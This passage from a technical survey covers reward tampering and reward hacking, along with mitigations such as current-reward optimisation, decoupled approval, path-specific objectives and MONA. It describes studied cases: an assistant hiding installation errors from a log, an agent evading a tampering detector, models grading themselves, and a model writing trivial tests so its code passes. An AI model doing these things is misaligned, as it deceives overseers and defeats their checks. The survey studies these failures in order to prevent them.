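*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) dropped that requirement. Its method works with algorithms that learn from a store of past experience, and treats each new experience as a possible change to what the agent will pursue. It trains one copy of the agent with the new experience and another without it. It scores the two policies using the agent's current estimates of reward and long-run value, and stores the experience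 only if including it doesn't lower the score. If each policy's estimated return is within ε of its true return, accepting an experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out.

In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to 10, though the true reward still favours diamonds. The ordinary algorithm exploited the switch. The modified algorithm did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, here and in six other environments, including three simulated robot-control tasks.

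The agent's initial estimates have to come from experience without hacking. For the gridworlds, this meant training first in a copy with the means of hacking removed. In the one gridworld where Opryshko and colleagues varied this pretraining, leaving it out made the method no better than the ordinary algorithm. In five of the seven environments, an agent with a frozen pretrained reward model did as well as one trained on the true reward, so the clean data probably provided much of the protection. Where the frozen model contained errors, also checking each experience improved the results.

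The checks made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. They also fail to block a hack if the agent already estimates it to be valuable, and they can entrench a bad initial estimate. For example, an agent that starts out valuing rocks would have the same trouble accepting a correction as the agent that walks around the user.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

The argument that an agent will at most want to preserve its reward function depends on three assumptions, each corresponding to arrows missing from the diagram.

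The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, the agent may want to rewrite it to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate, even though the agent judges the result by its current reward function.

The reward function must also be uninformative about how the world will develop. If it is informative, an agent that plans for its future selves may tamper with it to learn something, for example from the user's reaction to the change. TI-ignoring agents don't need this assumption, provided they plan as if they will never observe their future reward functions.

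Finally, rewards must be state-based. The present function may score what happens in the world at a future time, but not what the reward function will be at that time. If the initial function in the gridworld also gave a bonus for every step on which the diamond parameter is +1, the agent would go and switch that tile. Scoring the future with its present function would not prevent this, because that function itself rewards the change.

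Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems may not fully meet these conditions. They recommend judging case by case how badly an assumption fails and what results.

### Learning the intended reward function

An agent that evaluates everything with its current reward function cannot prepare for a correction to that function. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that can, both of which make the reward depend on something the agent cannot alter.

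In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function Θ_* itself. It doesn't know this function, but the user provides data about it, and the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\Theta_* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\Theta_*)\, P(\text{data, states} \mid \Theta_*, \text{actions})$$

The data affect the reward only through the agent's later choices. When every path from a variable to utility passes through the agent's own decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. Under assumptions like the three above, the data can be informative only about the intended reward function, so the agent has an incentive to get good data. In the gridworld, it goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy. It wouldn't update its beliefs about the intended reward function based on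 a source it knew to be unreliable.

The design is easy to implement incorrectly. If a programmer has the agent form a best guess from the data so far and use it to evaluate every future plan, the result is a TI-ignoring agent. When a direct learner simulates a future, it has to include what it would learn along the way.

It also depends heavily on the likelihood, the second factor in the formula, which specifies what data the user would provide under each possible Θ_*. The agent never observes Θ_* or the intended reward, so it cannot learn the likelihood from experience, and the designer must supply it. One proposal is to assume the user acts more or less rationally in pursuit of the task. But data the agent has tampered with need not look like the actions of a rational user. With a wrong likelihood, the agent may also dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

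In the counterfactual design, the designer chooses a fixed policy that should have little influence on the user. The agent works out what its reward function would have become if that policy had been acting all along, then uses that function to score the states it actually brings about. The designer doesn't need to supply a likelihood. If the fixed policy in the gridworld goes to the user and stays there, for example, the user would have set the parameters to favour diamonds. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict this and gather diamonds, whatever the current values of the parameter tiles.

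In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues use the example of an envelope to explain the idea. If an agent's task is to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes in the envelope during the next hour, the agent can write one itself. If its task is to maximise the function somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, it can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about that function from its own message.

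To find the counterfactual function, the agent must be able to learn how its reward function changes, and those changes must follow the same process in the real and hypothetical cases. The agent may also disregard a genuine correction that the user wouldn't have made under the fixed policy, such as one prompted by something the agent did. Both designs can require a lot of computation, and both still give the agent an incentive to seek information. This incentive is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences.

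### Agents that steer what they learn

Armstrong and colleagues give a general account of when an agent can manipulate the process that determines its reward function. After a complete history h of actions and observations, a learning process ρ assigns a probability to each candidate reward function R. The agent maximises the expected value of whichever function it ends up with:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

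Here π is the policy and ξ is the prior, which assigns a probability to every environment μ the agent might be in. The history appears twice in the second sum because it determines both how well the agent does according to R and how likely R is to be the function that counts.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles which reward function is right, so that the history can only reveal it. Formally, there must be a distribution η over reward functions, given the environment, such that

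$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

Being unriggable is a weaker property. It requires only that the agent cannot change, on average, what it will learn. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy π, starting from any partial history h_m. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true.

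Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child is certain that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child picks the reward function by picking the parent. If the parents are sure to agree and the two answers are equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child learns the same fact from either parent.

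If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks. But the process is influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines which reward function it gets. The correct reward function is then not a fact about the world that the child can discover.

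Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a 4 × 3 gridworld and trained agents by Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set-up. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is one square from the start and the mother is two squares away in the other direction. An agent that asks neither parent gives each reward function a weight of one half. The researchers compared the agents with a counterfactual agent, whose reward function is the one the mother would name if asked. "True reward" means reward according to that function.

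| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Reward by its own reckoning | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
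| Always agree, even odds | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents are certain to disagree, the standard agent visits the mother only to obtain an answer it could already predict, even though going straight to the money would have been better according to both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, an optimal agent will make one under some relabelling of the reward functions. When both parents would answer "doctor", the agent does not ask, because half the value of the money is more than the full value of a medical career.

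An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

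An uninfluenceable process may still learn a reward function that nobody wanted. Over a large enough set of environments, any unriggable process has the same average reward function as some uninfluenceable process, and so the same optimal behaviour. In the example of the child with two independent parents, one such uninfluenceable process assigns a reward function of one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both parents would answer "banker". This satisfies the definition of uninfluenceable but doesn't match either parent's advice.

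The main drawback Armstrong and colleagues concede is that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to define a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking one. They leave open whether there is a compromise that is almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

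Everitt and colleagues suggest one possible combination, in which the agent would learn its reward function by an uninfluenceable process but plan as if that process will never change. The agent would then have no incentive to stop the user from changing the process. If the learning started to go wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, which would turn the agent into a TI-ignoring one.

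## Tampering with the information the reward function receives, 2019–2021

Current-reward-function optimisation removes an agent's reason to rewrite its reward function, but the reward function still depends on information about the world. Everitt and colleagues next consider an agent that falsifies this information instead of rewriting the function. They use a partially observed Markov decision process, in which neither the agent nor the reward function has direct access to the state of the world.

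### Changing what an observation means

At time t the world is in state S_t. The reward function receives an observation O_t and turns it into a reward:

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t) \qquad\qquad R_t = R(O_t; \Theta^R_t)$$

The state includes the facts that matter to the task, such as where the diamonds are. The parameter Θ^O describes how those facts become an observation. For a camera, it would cover the direction the camera points in and anything stuck to the lens. The designers want the agent to raise its reward by changing the state, but the causal influence diagram also contains a path that bypasses the task:

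$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta^O_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

The agent may therefore have an incentive to influence Θ^O.

Some changes to Θ^O are harmless. When a robot turns its head, the relation between the room and the camera's picture changes, as its designers expect. Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation outside the range the designers intended. They also define the relation in terms of task-relevant features, because a camera always shows whatever is in front of it. If an agent holds a photograph of diamonds up to the lens, the picture still depends on the full state of the world in the same way, but its relation to the diamonds has changed.

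*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines interference without referring to the designers' intentions. In its setting, an assistant and a person want the same thing but see different parts of the world. An action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if somebody could produce the second from the first by adding noise or dropping detail, but not the reverse.

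This definition also covers some helpful behaviour. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that shares the person's goals exactly must sometimes interfere, because its choice of what to obscure can convey something only it knows. The assistant may also hide details from a person who makes more mistakes with complete information. A loss of information therefore does not by itself show that an agent is cheating.

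### Fake diamonds

In Everitt and colleagues' gridworld for this problem, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its most recent observation of the goal area. Each time the agent visits a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in one of the four visible positions, and another tile adds fake rocks in the same way. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

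The agent gets the most observed reward by visiting the diamond tile until fake diamonds fill its view, then going to the goal area. The grid contains only one real diamond. If the goal area fills the view and each visible diamond is worth 1, the agent gets 4 per step by faking diamonds and at most 1 by doing the task. Its intended reward is 0 if it leaves the real diamond where it was.

Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't prevent this, because the present reward function also gives 4 to a view of four diamonds. Extending the method would mean judging the future with the present Θ^O as well, by asking what an untouched camera would show. An earlier version of the paper explains why this is harder. The reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, so the designer can let the agent run it on imagined futures. The designer has no comparable program for the camera, because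 the relation between the world and a camera picture is highly complex and outside the designer's control.

### Shared and separate observations

Because the agent and the reward function share one observation in this gridworld, tampering is partly self-defeating. The diagram contains the path

$$O_t \rightarrow A_t \rightarrow R_{t+1}$$

The agent uses its observation to choose its next action, so covering the camera leaves it partly blind. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agents had the same problem when their delusion box hid threats from them. But partial blindness discourages tampering only to the extent that the agent needs to see. In the gridworld, an agent that remembers the way to the goal area can go there and stand still with the camera covered.

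Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a result for an agent with no such need. They assume that one manipulating action always produces the maximum reward of 1, whatever the state, and is available at every step. Actions that affect the observation only through the task produce an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, manipulating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Taking one task action and then continuing as well as possible is worth at most

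$$r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The difference is at least 1 − r, so an optimal agent always manipulates, even if honest work would earn a reward of 0.99. It needs no observations to do this, because the same action works everywhere. The proof relies on strong assumptions and does not cover a manipulation that sometimes fails or that the agent has to keep adjusting.

If the grader and the agent have separate observations, the agent can falsify the grader's without losing any information itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an assistant that sees the full state while a person judges its work from a log file. In one example, the assistant can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors, and can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person assigns probability p to a failed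 installation with hidden errors, and 1 − p to the assistant not having tried.

Suppose that not trying is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant redirected the errors, so only failures affect the comparison. When the assistant hides a failure, the person sees nothing about CUDA in the log. If they assign probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to no attempt, they value the outcome at −6p. Hiding the failure therefore earns more reward than reporting it whenever p is below 5/6, although its true value is lower by 1. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where their calculation predicted.

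Besides making failures look better, a policy judged through a separate observation can distort its behaviour to avoid being underrated. For example, a person who sees an empty log might wrongly suspect that the assistant skipped a step it had completed, so the assistant may produce long logs that the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if the state fully determines the observation, a policy that looks optimal to the person but isn't must differ from a truly optimal policy in at least one of two ways. It makes the person overestimate its performance more, or it earns less true reward while reducing how much the person underestimates its performance.

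In Lang and colleagues' model, the relation between state and observation never changes. Redirecting the errors leads to a state in which the log doesn't show them. One could also describe this as a change to Θ^O, and the assistant's incentive would be the same.

### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function that takes only the latest picture as input cannot distinguish a real diamond from a fake one. If its input also includes every earlier observation and action, it can detect that the agent visited the tile that adds fakes. Dewey's observation-utility agents used the same kind of record.

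*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contains a short argument that a suitable history-based reward exists. Suppose that every few steps, the agent gets a reward if and only if it has behaved as intended throughout its history. If some policy can reliably meet this condition, an optimal agent will do so too.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a deterministic policy that reliably does the task. The history records everything the agent has seen and done, so the reward function can compare each action with the one that policy would have chosen and stop giving reward at the first mismatch. In the gridworld, the agent would keep its reward only by moving up one tile, then moving right, and then standing still. An agent that went to collect fake diamonds would lose its reward, whatever its camera showed.

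But to write this reward function, the designer must already have the policy. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it would usually be easier to run that policy directly. Designers want a reward function that detects when a task is complete and lets the agent find an efficient way to complete it. That is difficult when the agent can alter the observations that would show completion. In the gridworld, the designer could compromise by accepting any route to the diamond but giving no reward after the agent visits the tile that adds fakes. This would work only if the designer could list every method of faking.

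*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists further obstacles when the reward function is learned. The model must be able to represent the right function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, and the agent trained on it must end up close enough to the intended behaviour. A history-based reward also can't stop reward function tampering by itself, because once the agent has installed a new function, the old one can no longer penalise it for doing so.

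Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, propose a method for language-model agents that also uses the history but does not prescribe a policy. The task reward depends on a partial view of the rollout, while a monitor searches the full rollout for deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the agent is penalized for those the verifier upholds. The researchers prove that the resulting equilibrium contains no deception if the verifier is accurate enough and the penalties outweigh the gains from deception. The method therefore requires a reliable verifier rather than a known policy.

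### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. Everitt and colleagues express this as a reward R(B_t; Θ^R), where B_t is the agent's belief state, a summary of the history that it uses to predict what it will observe. The belief state could be a probability for each possible state of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. Observations then affect the reward only by informing the agent's beliefs. If the agent knows it has put four fake diamonds in its view, it doesn't believe there are four diamonds in the goal area and gets no reward for them.

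A belief state contains no more information than the history it summarises, so history-based rewards can capture every task that belief-based rewards can. The advantage of belief-based rewards is that the agent has already interpreted the history.

The reward function must still interpret the belief state. In Everitt and colleagues' example, one predictive model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that returns the first number would give 0.9 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. If it misinterprets some belief states, the agent may also be able to earn reward by entering them without doing the task.

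The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on a similar problem. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a system that is excellent at predicting what the vault's cameras will show. The system might predict a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay there, or because it predicts that somebody will tamper with the cameras. ARC wants to tell these cases apart. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described extracting such knowledge from a model as an unsolved problem, partly because it requires translating the model's concepts into human ones.

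The belief state must also track the task. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real diamond only if some possible future observation depends on where that diamond is. The gridworld meets this condition because the view is initially accurate and the agent can later clear any fakes. If the fakes were permanent, an agent with a fully covered view would see four diamonds forever, and its model could predict this without representing the real one. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when the belief state clearly shows that the task is complete, which would give the agent an incentive to make observations that resolve any uncertainty about this.

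The earlier version of the paper argues that the agent will not corrupt its own beliefs as long as it evaluates policies by its current beliefs about the future. Suppose the gridworld contained a device that made the agent believe the goal area was full of diamonds. The agent would predict that using the device would not move any diamonds there, so it would gather diamonds instead. An agent that evaluated policies by what it would later believe might use the device.

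Changes to the predictive model can still cause trouble. If further training switched the representation from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), a fixed reward function would make the agent pursue the opposite outcome. An agent that plans for its future selves therefore has a reason to influence its later predictive model, Θ^PM, through the path

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta^{PM}_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow B_3 \rightarrow R_3$$

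An agent that plans for changes to its objective and model may try to preserve its present model, even against training that would improve its predictions, or to ensure that its reward function changes to match the new model. TI-ignoring agents, which plan as if their present objective and model will stay in use, lack this incentive if the reward function is fixed, the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent plans as if its future selves will learn nothing from inspecting later predictive models.

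Everitt and colleagues combine this with the remedy for reward function tampering. At time k, the resulting agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t>k} R(B^k_t; \Theta^R_k)$$

where B^k_t is the belief state that its current predictive model would produce at time t. Under their assumptions, neither form of tampering helps the agent, but they leave turning the design into a practical, scalable algorithm to future work.

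The argument treats the predictive model and the part that chooses actions as a single agent. In practice, when developers train a policy inside a learned world model, the policy may exploit the model's errors and score well there but fail in the real environment. The earlier version of the paper acknowledges this and says it is likely to be relatively harmless, since it usually makes the agent ineffective.

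### Applying the model to a language-model judge

Everitt and colleagues do not discuss language-model judges, so applying their model to such judges requires interpretation. A rubric most resembles Θ^R, and a transcript or log most resembles the observation O_t. Θ^O is then whatever turns events into that text, such as the logging settings or a summary written by the policy.

On this reading, the remedies for reward function tampering apply to rubrics. The developer can score a response with the rubric in place before the rollout, or with the one that would have existed without the policy's influence. The history-based remedy suits logs better, because a log has to record what the policy does and so can't be set in advance. If the training software records every command and shows the record to the judge, the judge can see that the assistant in Lang and colleagues' example redirected its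 errors, even though the errors don't appear in the log.

Belief-based rewards are harder to apply because a developer would have to read the policy's beliefs from the network's internal activations. Asking the policy what it believes only produces more text that the policy controls. Africa and Ting tested an extreme case by training two small language models to complete a task and then grade their own answers, with the grade as the reward. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external measure as the reward, accuracy was about 0.20.

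Africa and Ting also had models grade themselves without letting the grade affect the reward. On summaries, these grades still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. The models' existing overconfidence could therefore account for more than half of the 0.92 gap, and control over the reward for the rest.

Retrieved text can serve as part of a judge's grading standard or as an input. If the judge reads earlier answers with their scores before grading a new one, those examples act like a rubric. The developer can protect them by choosing them before the policy responds, from a collection the policy cannot add to. If the judge reads retrieved documents to check whether a response is true, the documents are inputs. Choosing them in advance could leave the judge without the evidence it needs, so the developer has to control where they come from.

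If a search is based on the policy's response, the policy can influence what the judge reads even when it cannot edit the collection being searched. For example, it could learn wording that retrieves leniently scored examples. Searching with the task alone prevents this and works for retrieving examples that set a standard. But when the judge has to check the claims in a response, the search must depend on those claims, so the policy keeps some influence.

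## Taking feedback out of the policy's reach, 2020–2025

The remedies described so far mostly assume an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world. From 2020, researchers at DeepMind and their collaborators looked for similar protection in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from whatever feedback it receives. Their methods change which feedback reinforces which action, so that a policy gains less by corrupting its feedback.

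### A reward made of movable blocks

In most simulators, reward reaches the learning algorithm through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect, so these simulators cannot be used to test whether an agent would tamper with its reward. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) removed this channel from a 3D environment. All feedback to the agent passes through registers, which are physical objects in the simulated world that the agent can push, carry or throw.

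The main type of register is a pair of blocks, a base and an offset, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. To record a value, the software places the offset block that distance from the base block's original position. If the agent moves the offset block, the value is wrong until the software next writes to the register. If the agent moves the base block, all later values are wrong too.

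The mathematical model behind REALab extends the corrupt-reward process by letting the agent ask for feedback on something other than what it is doing. At time t the agent takes an action A_t and submits a query K_t. A feedback function δ determines the true answer, and a corruption function c determines what the agent receives:

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c\big(S_{t+1}, K_t, \delta(S_t, K_t)\big)$$

The true answer depends on the state before the action, while the corruption depends on the state after it. The researchers evaluate the agent using the true task reward, which is a separate quantity.

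In the task *Unlock Door*, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

Kumar and colleagues measure tampering by comparing the value the software wrote to a register with the value the agent read. They have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from clumsiness, since an agent can accidentally knock a block over on its way to an apple. They therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline and looking at its true return as well as the corruption.

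### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used REALab to test agents that learn from approval, a rating of an action that already accounts for the action's long-term consequences. The agent therefore only has to maximise the rating of its next action.

Approval alone does not remove the incentive to tamper. If the agent receives a rating for the action it has just taken, and that action moved the register, the corrupted rating reinforces the very action that corrupted it. A supervisor could prevent this by rating every proposed action before the agent takes it, but the agent would then have to wait at every step. Decoupled approval gives similar protection without the wait. In state s, one step of training goes as follows:

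1. The agent draws an action a from its policy and, independently, a query k from the same policy.
2. It takes action a, which leads to a new state s′ and may corrupt the feedback.
3. It receives a possibly corrupted rating d̃ of the query k.
4. The algorithm uses this rating to adjust the probability of k, not of a.

With learning rate α, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

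Suppose that corruption adds an amount c_{s′} to the rating, and that this amount depends on the new state but not on the query. Leaving out α, the expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

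The last term splits into a product because the corruption results from a, and the agent drew a and k independently. Its second factor is zero, because the probabilities of all possible queries always sum to 1:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

What remains is the update that honest ratings would have produced.

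For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to work, which has a true approval of 1, or to press a button, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent receives ratings of the actions it takes, it gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. With decoupling, the agent presses the button during half of the queries about each action, so the average rating is 6 for working and 5 for pressing. The difference of 1 is the same as it would be without the button.

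The updates are correct only on average. When the agent presses the button while asking about pressing it, it receives a 10, and that single update goes in the wrong direction. Larger corruptions therefore make learning noisier, even though they don't bias it.

### When decoupling fails

Uesato and colleagues think the assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings of queries about those same actions. If the button instead added 10 only to ratings of button-pressing, the average rating for pressing would be 10 times the probability that the agent presses. The rating for working would still average 1, so training would favour pressing once its probability exceeded 10%. This fits the researchers' suggestion that decoupling may still work while such actions are rare.

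Much of the tampering that matters for rubrics is of this kind. A policy that rewrites a rubric to favour its own style of answer raises some answers' scores more than others.

Decoupled approval also requires accurate ratings of actions the agent never takes, so the supervisor has to imagine their consequences. If the agent can overwrite every rating with the same constant, no algorithm can learn from the feedback.

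### Results in REALab

In the experiments, the approval came from a neural network that had learned the task with secure rewards and was not designed to recognise or penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed values ever differed by more than 10. The results for *Unlock Door* are averages over two training runs.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
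|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the registers and ignored the apples. Agents that learned from approval without decoupling gathered apples, but they also picked up or threw any register next to their route. They made no detours to reach registers, because they maximised only the next rating. Most of the improvement over the standard agent therefore came from approval and short-sighted training. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients the rate fell to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering.

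Q-learning needed an extra correction because it otherwise updates the values of frequently queried actions more often. The uncorrected algorithm had a tampering rate of 19%, and Uesato and colleagues give an example in which it converges to tampering.

The detector failed even though it had caught every episode of tampering by an agent it hadn't been trained on. The agent that trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, this agent tampered without setting off the detector, so a developer who looked only at the detector's output would have underestimated how often it tampered.

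### Counting only permitted causal paths

Decoupled approval deals with corrupted feedback, but a designer may also want to stop an agent from using other parts of the world to get reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the state delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence could easily harm it. Their examples include a person's political beliefs and the physical implementation of a reward function.

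Let Z be the delicate part of the state and S the rest. An action can raise utility by three kinds of route:

- action → S → utility
- action → Z → utility
- action → S → Z → utility

A path-specific objective counts only the route that avoids Z. The designer picks a default action ā and scores a candidate action a by

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

This is the utility that results if a affects S as usual but Z develops as it would have after ā. The imagined Z does not depend on a, so no directed path leads from the action through Z to utility. The agent therefore has no control incentive over Z, according to the criterion for such incentives.

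In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. A standard agent pushes the person and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way, because it now evaluates its plans with the person in the river. It doesn't try to move the person to get more reward, or to keep them where they are.

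The objective is hard to compute when actions have effects over several steps. To score a, the designer needs the robust state S to respond to a where S affects utility directly, but to ā where S affects Z. No experiment can give S both values in the same run, so experiments alone cannot identify the objective. A designer with a good simulator can compute it under further assumptions.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how Z would have developed. The most principled is to simulate a trusted default policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how Z usually changes, or assume Z stays at its present value. Even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action.

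Several earlier methods are versions of this one. Current-reward-function optimisation keeps the reward function fixed, and the counterfactual design simulates a default policy. Decoupled approval uses the agent's own policy as the default but draws a separate sample from it.

Removing the incentive does not prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see, and treated the users' preferences as delicate. All three estimates slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But the preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method makes an agent safe only if unintended influence on the delicate state is mostly harmless. The researchers call this property stability and do not know how to prove it.

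### MONA

Simulating a counterfactual world is rarely practical for a language model. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, 2025), by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead limits how far back in a rollout each reward can reinforce behaviour. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model needs at least two steps to get an undesired reward. For example, it might write easy tests and then poor code that passes them.

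Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps. MONA chooses it to maximise

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn actions that help many steps later, but only if the overseer foresees the benefit. The overseer must not base r^A on what happens after the action.

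To implement MONA with a policy gradient, the developer splits each rollout into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains on the steps separately. If the policy wrote a rubric in one step and the response in another, MONA would train each step on its own reward, so a high score for the response would no longer reinforce a lax rubric.

The theorem about MONA's incentives compares the causal influence diagrams of the two methods. When an ordinary agent takes action a_i, it has a control incentive over the state s_i that the action directly affects, all later states, and the rewards from step i onwards. Each of these lies on a path such as

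$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

A MONA agent has a control incentive only over s_i and the two parts of its current reward, r_i^I and r_i^A. In the diagram for a_i, later rewards are not utility nodes, and no later state leads to a utility node. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a reward hack for a later step. But it still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for instance by making a human rater believe the action will turn out well.

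### Writing the tests and then the code

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, and gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first step.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote code. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the fraction of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. In the terms used for rubrics, the tests were a reward context that the policy wrote for itself.

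After about 500 training steps, the agent given ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its function returned the input unchanged. Later it learned to return a constant. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Across ten runs per method, ordinary training achieved a higher observed reward, while MONA did better on good-quality held-out tests.

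Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer. They acknowledge that this probably affected what the model explored. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this hack, but not how often it would with a normal prompt.

### Hiding an applicant's nationality

In the other language-model experiment, the model first summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only its own summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

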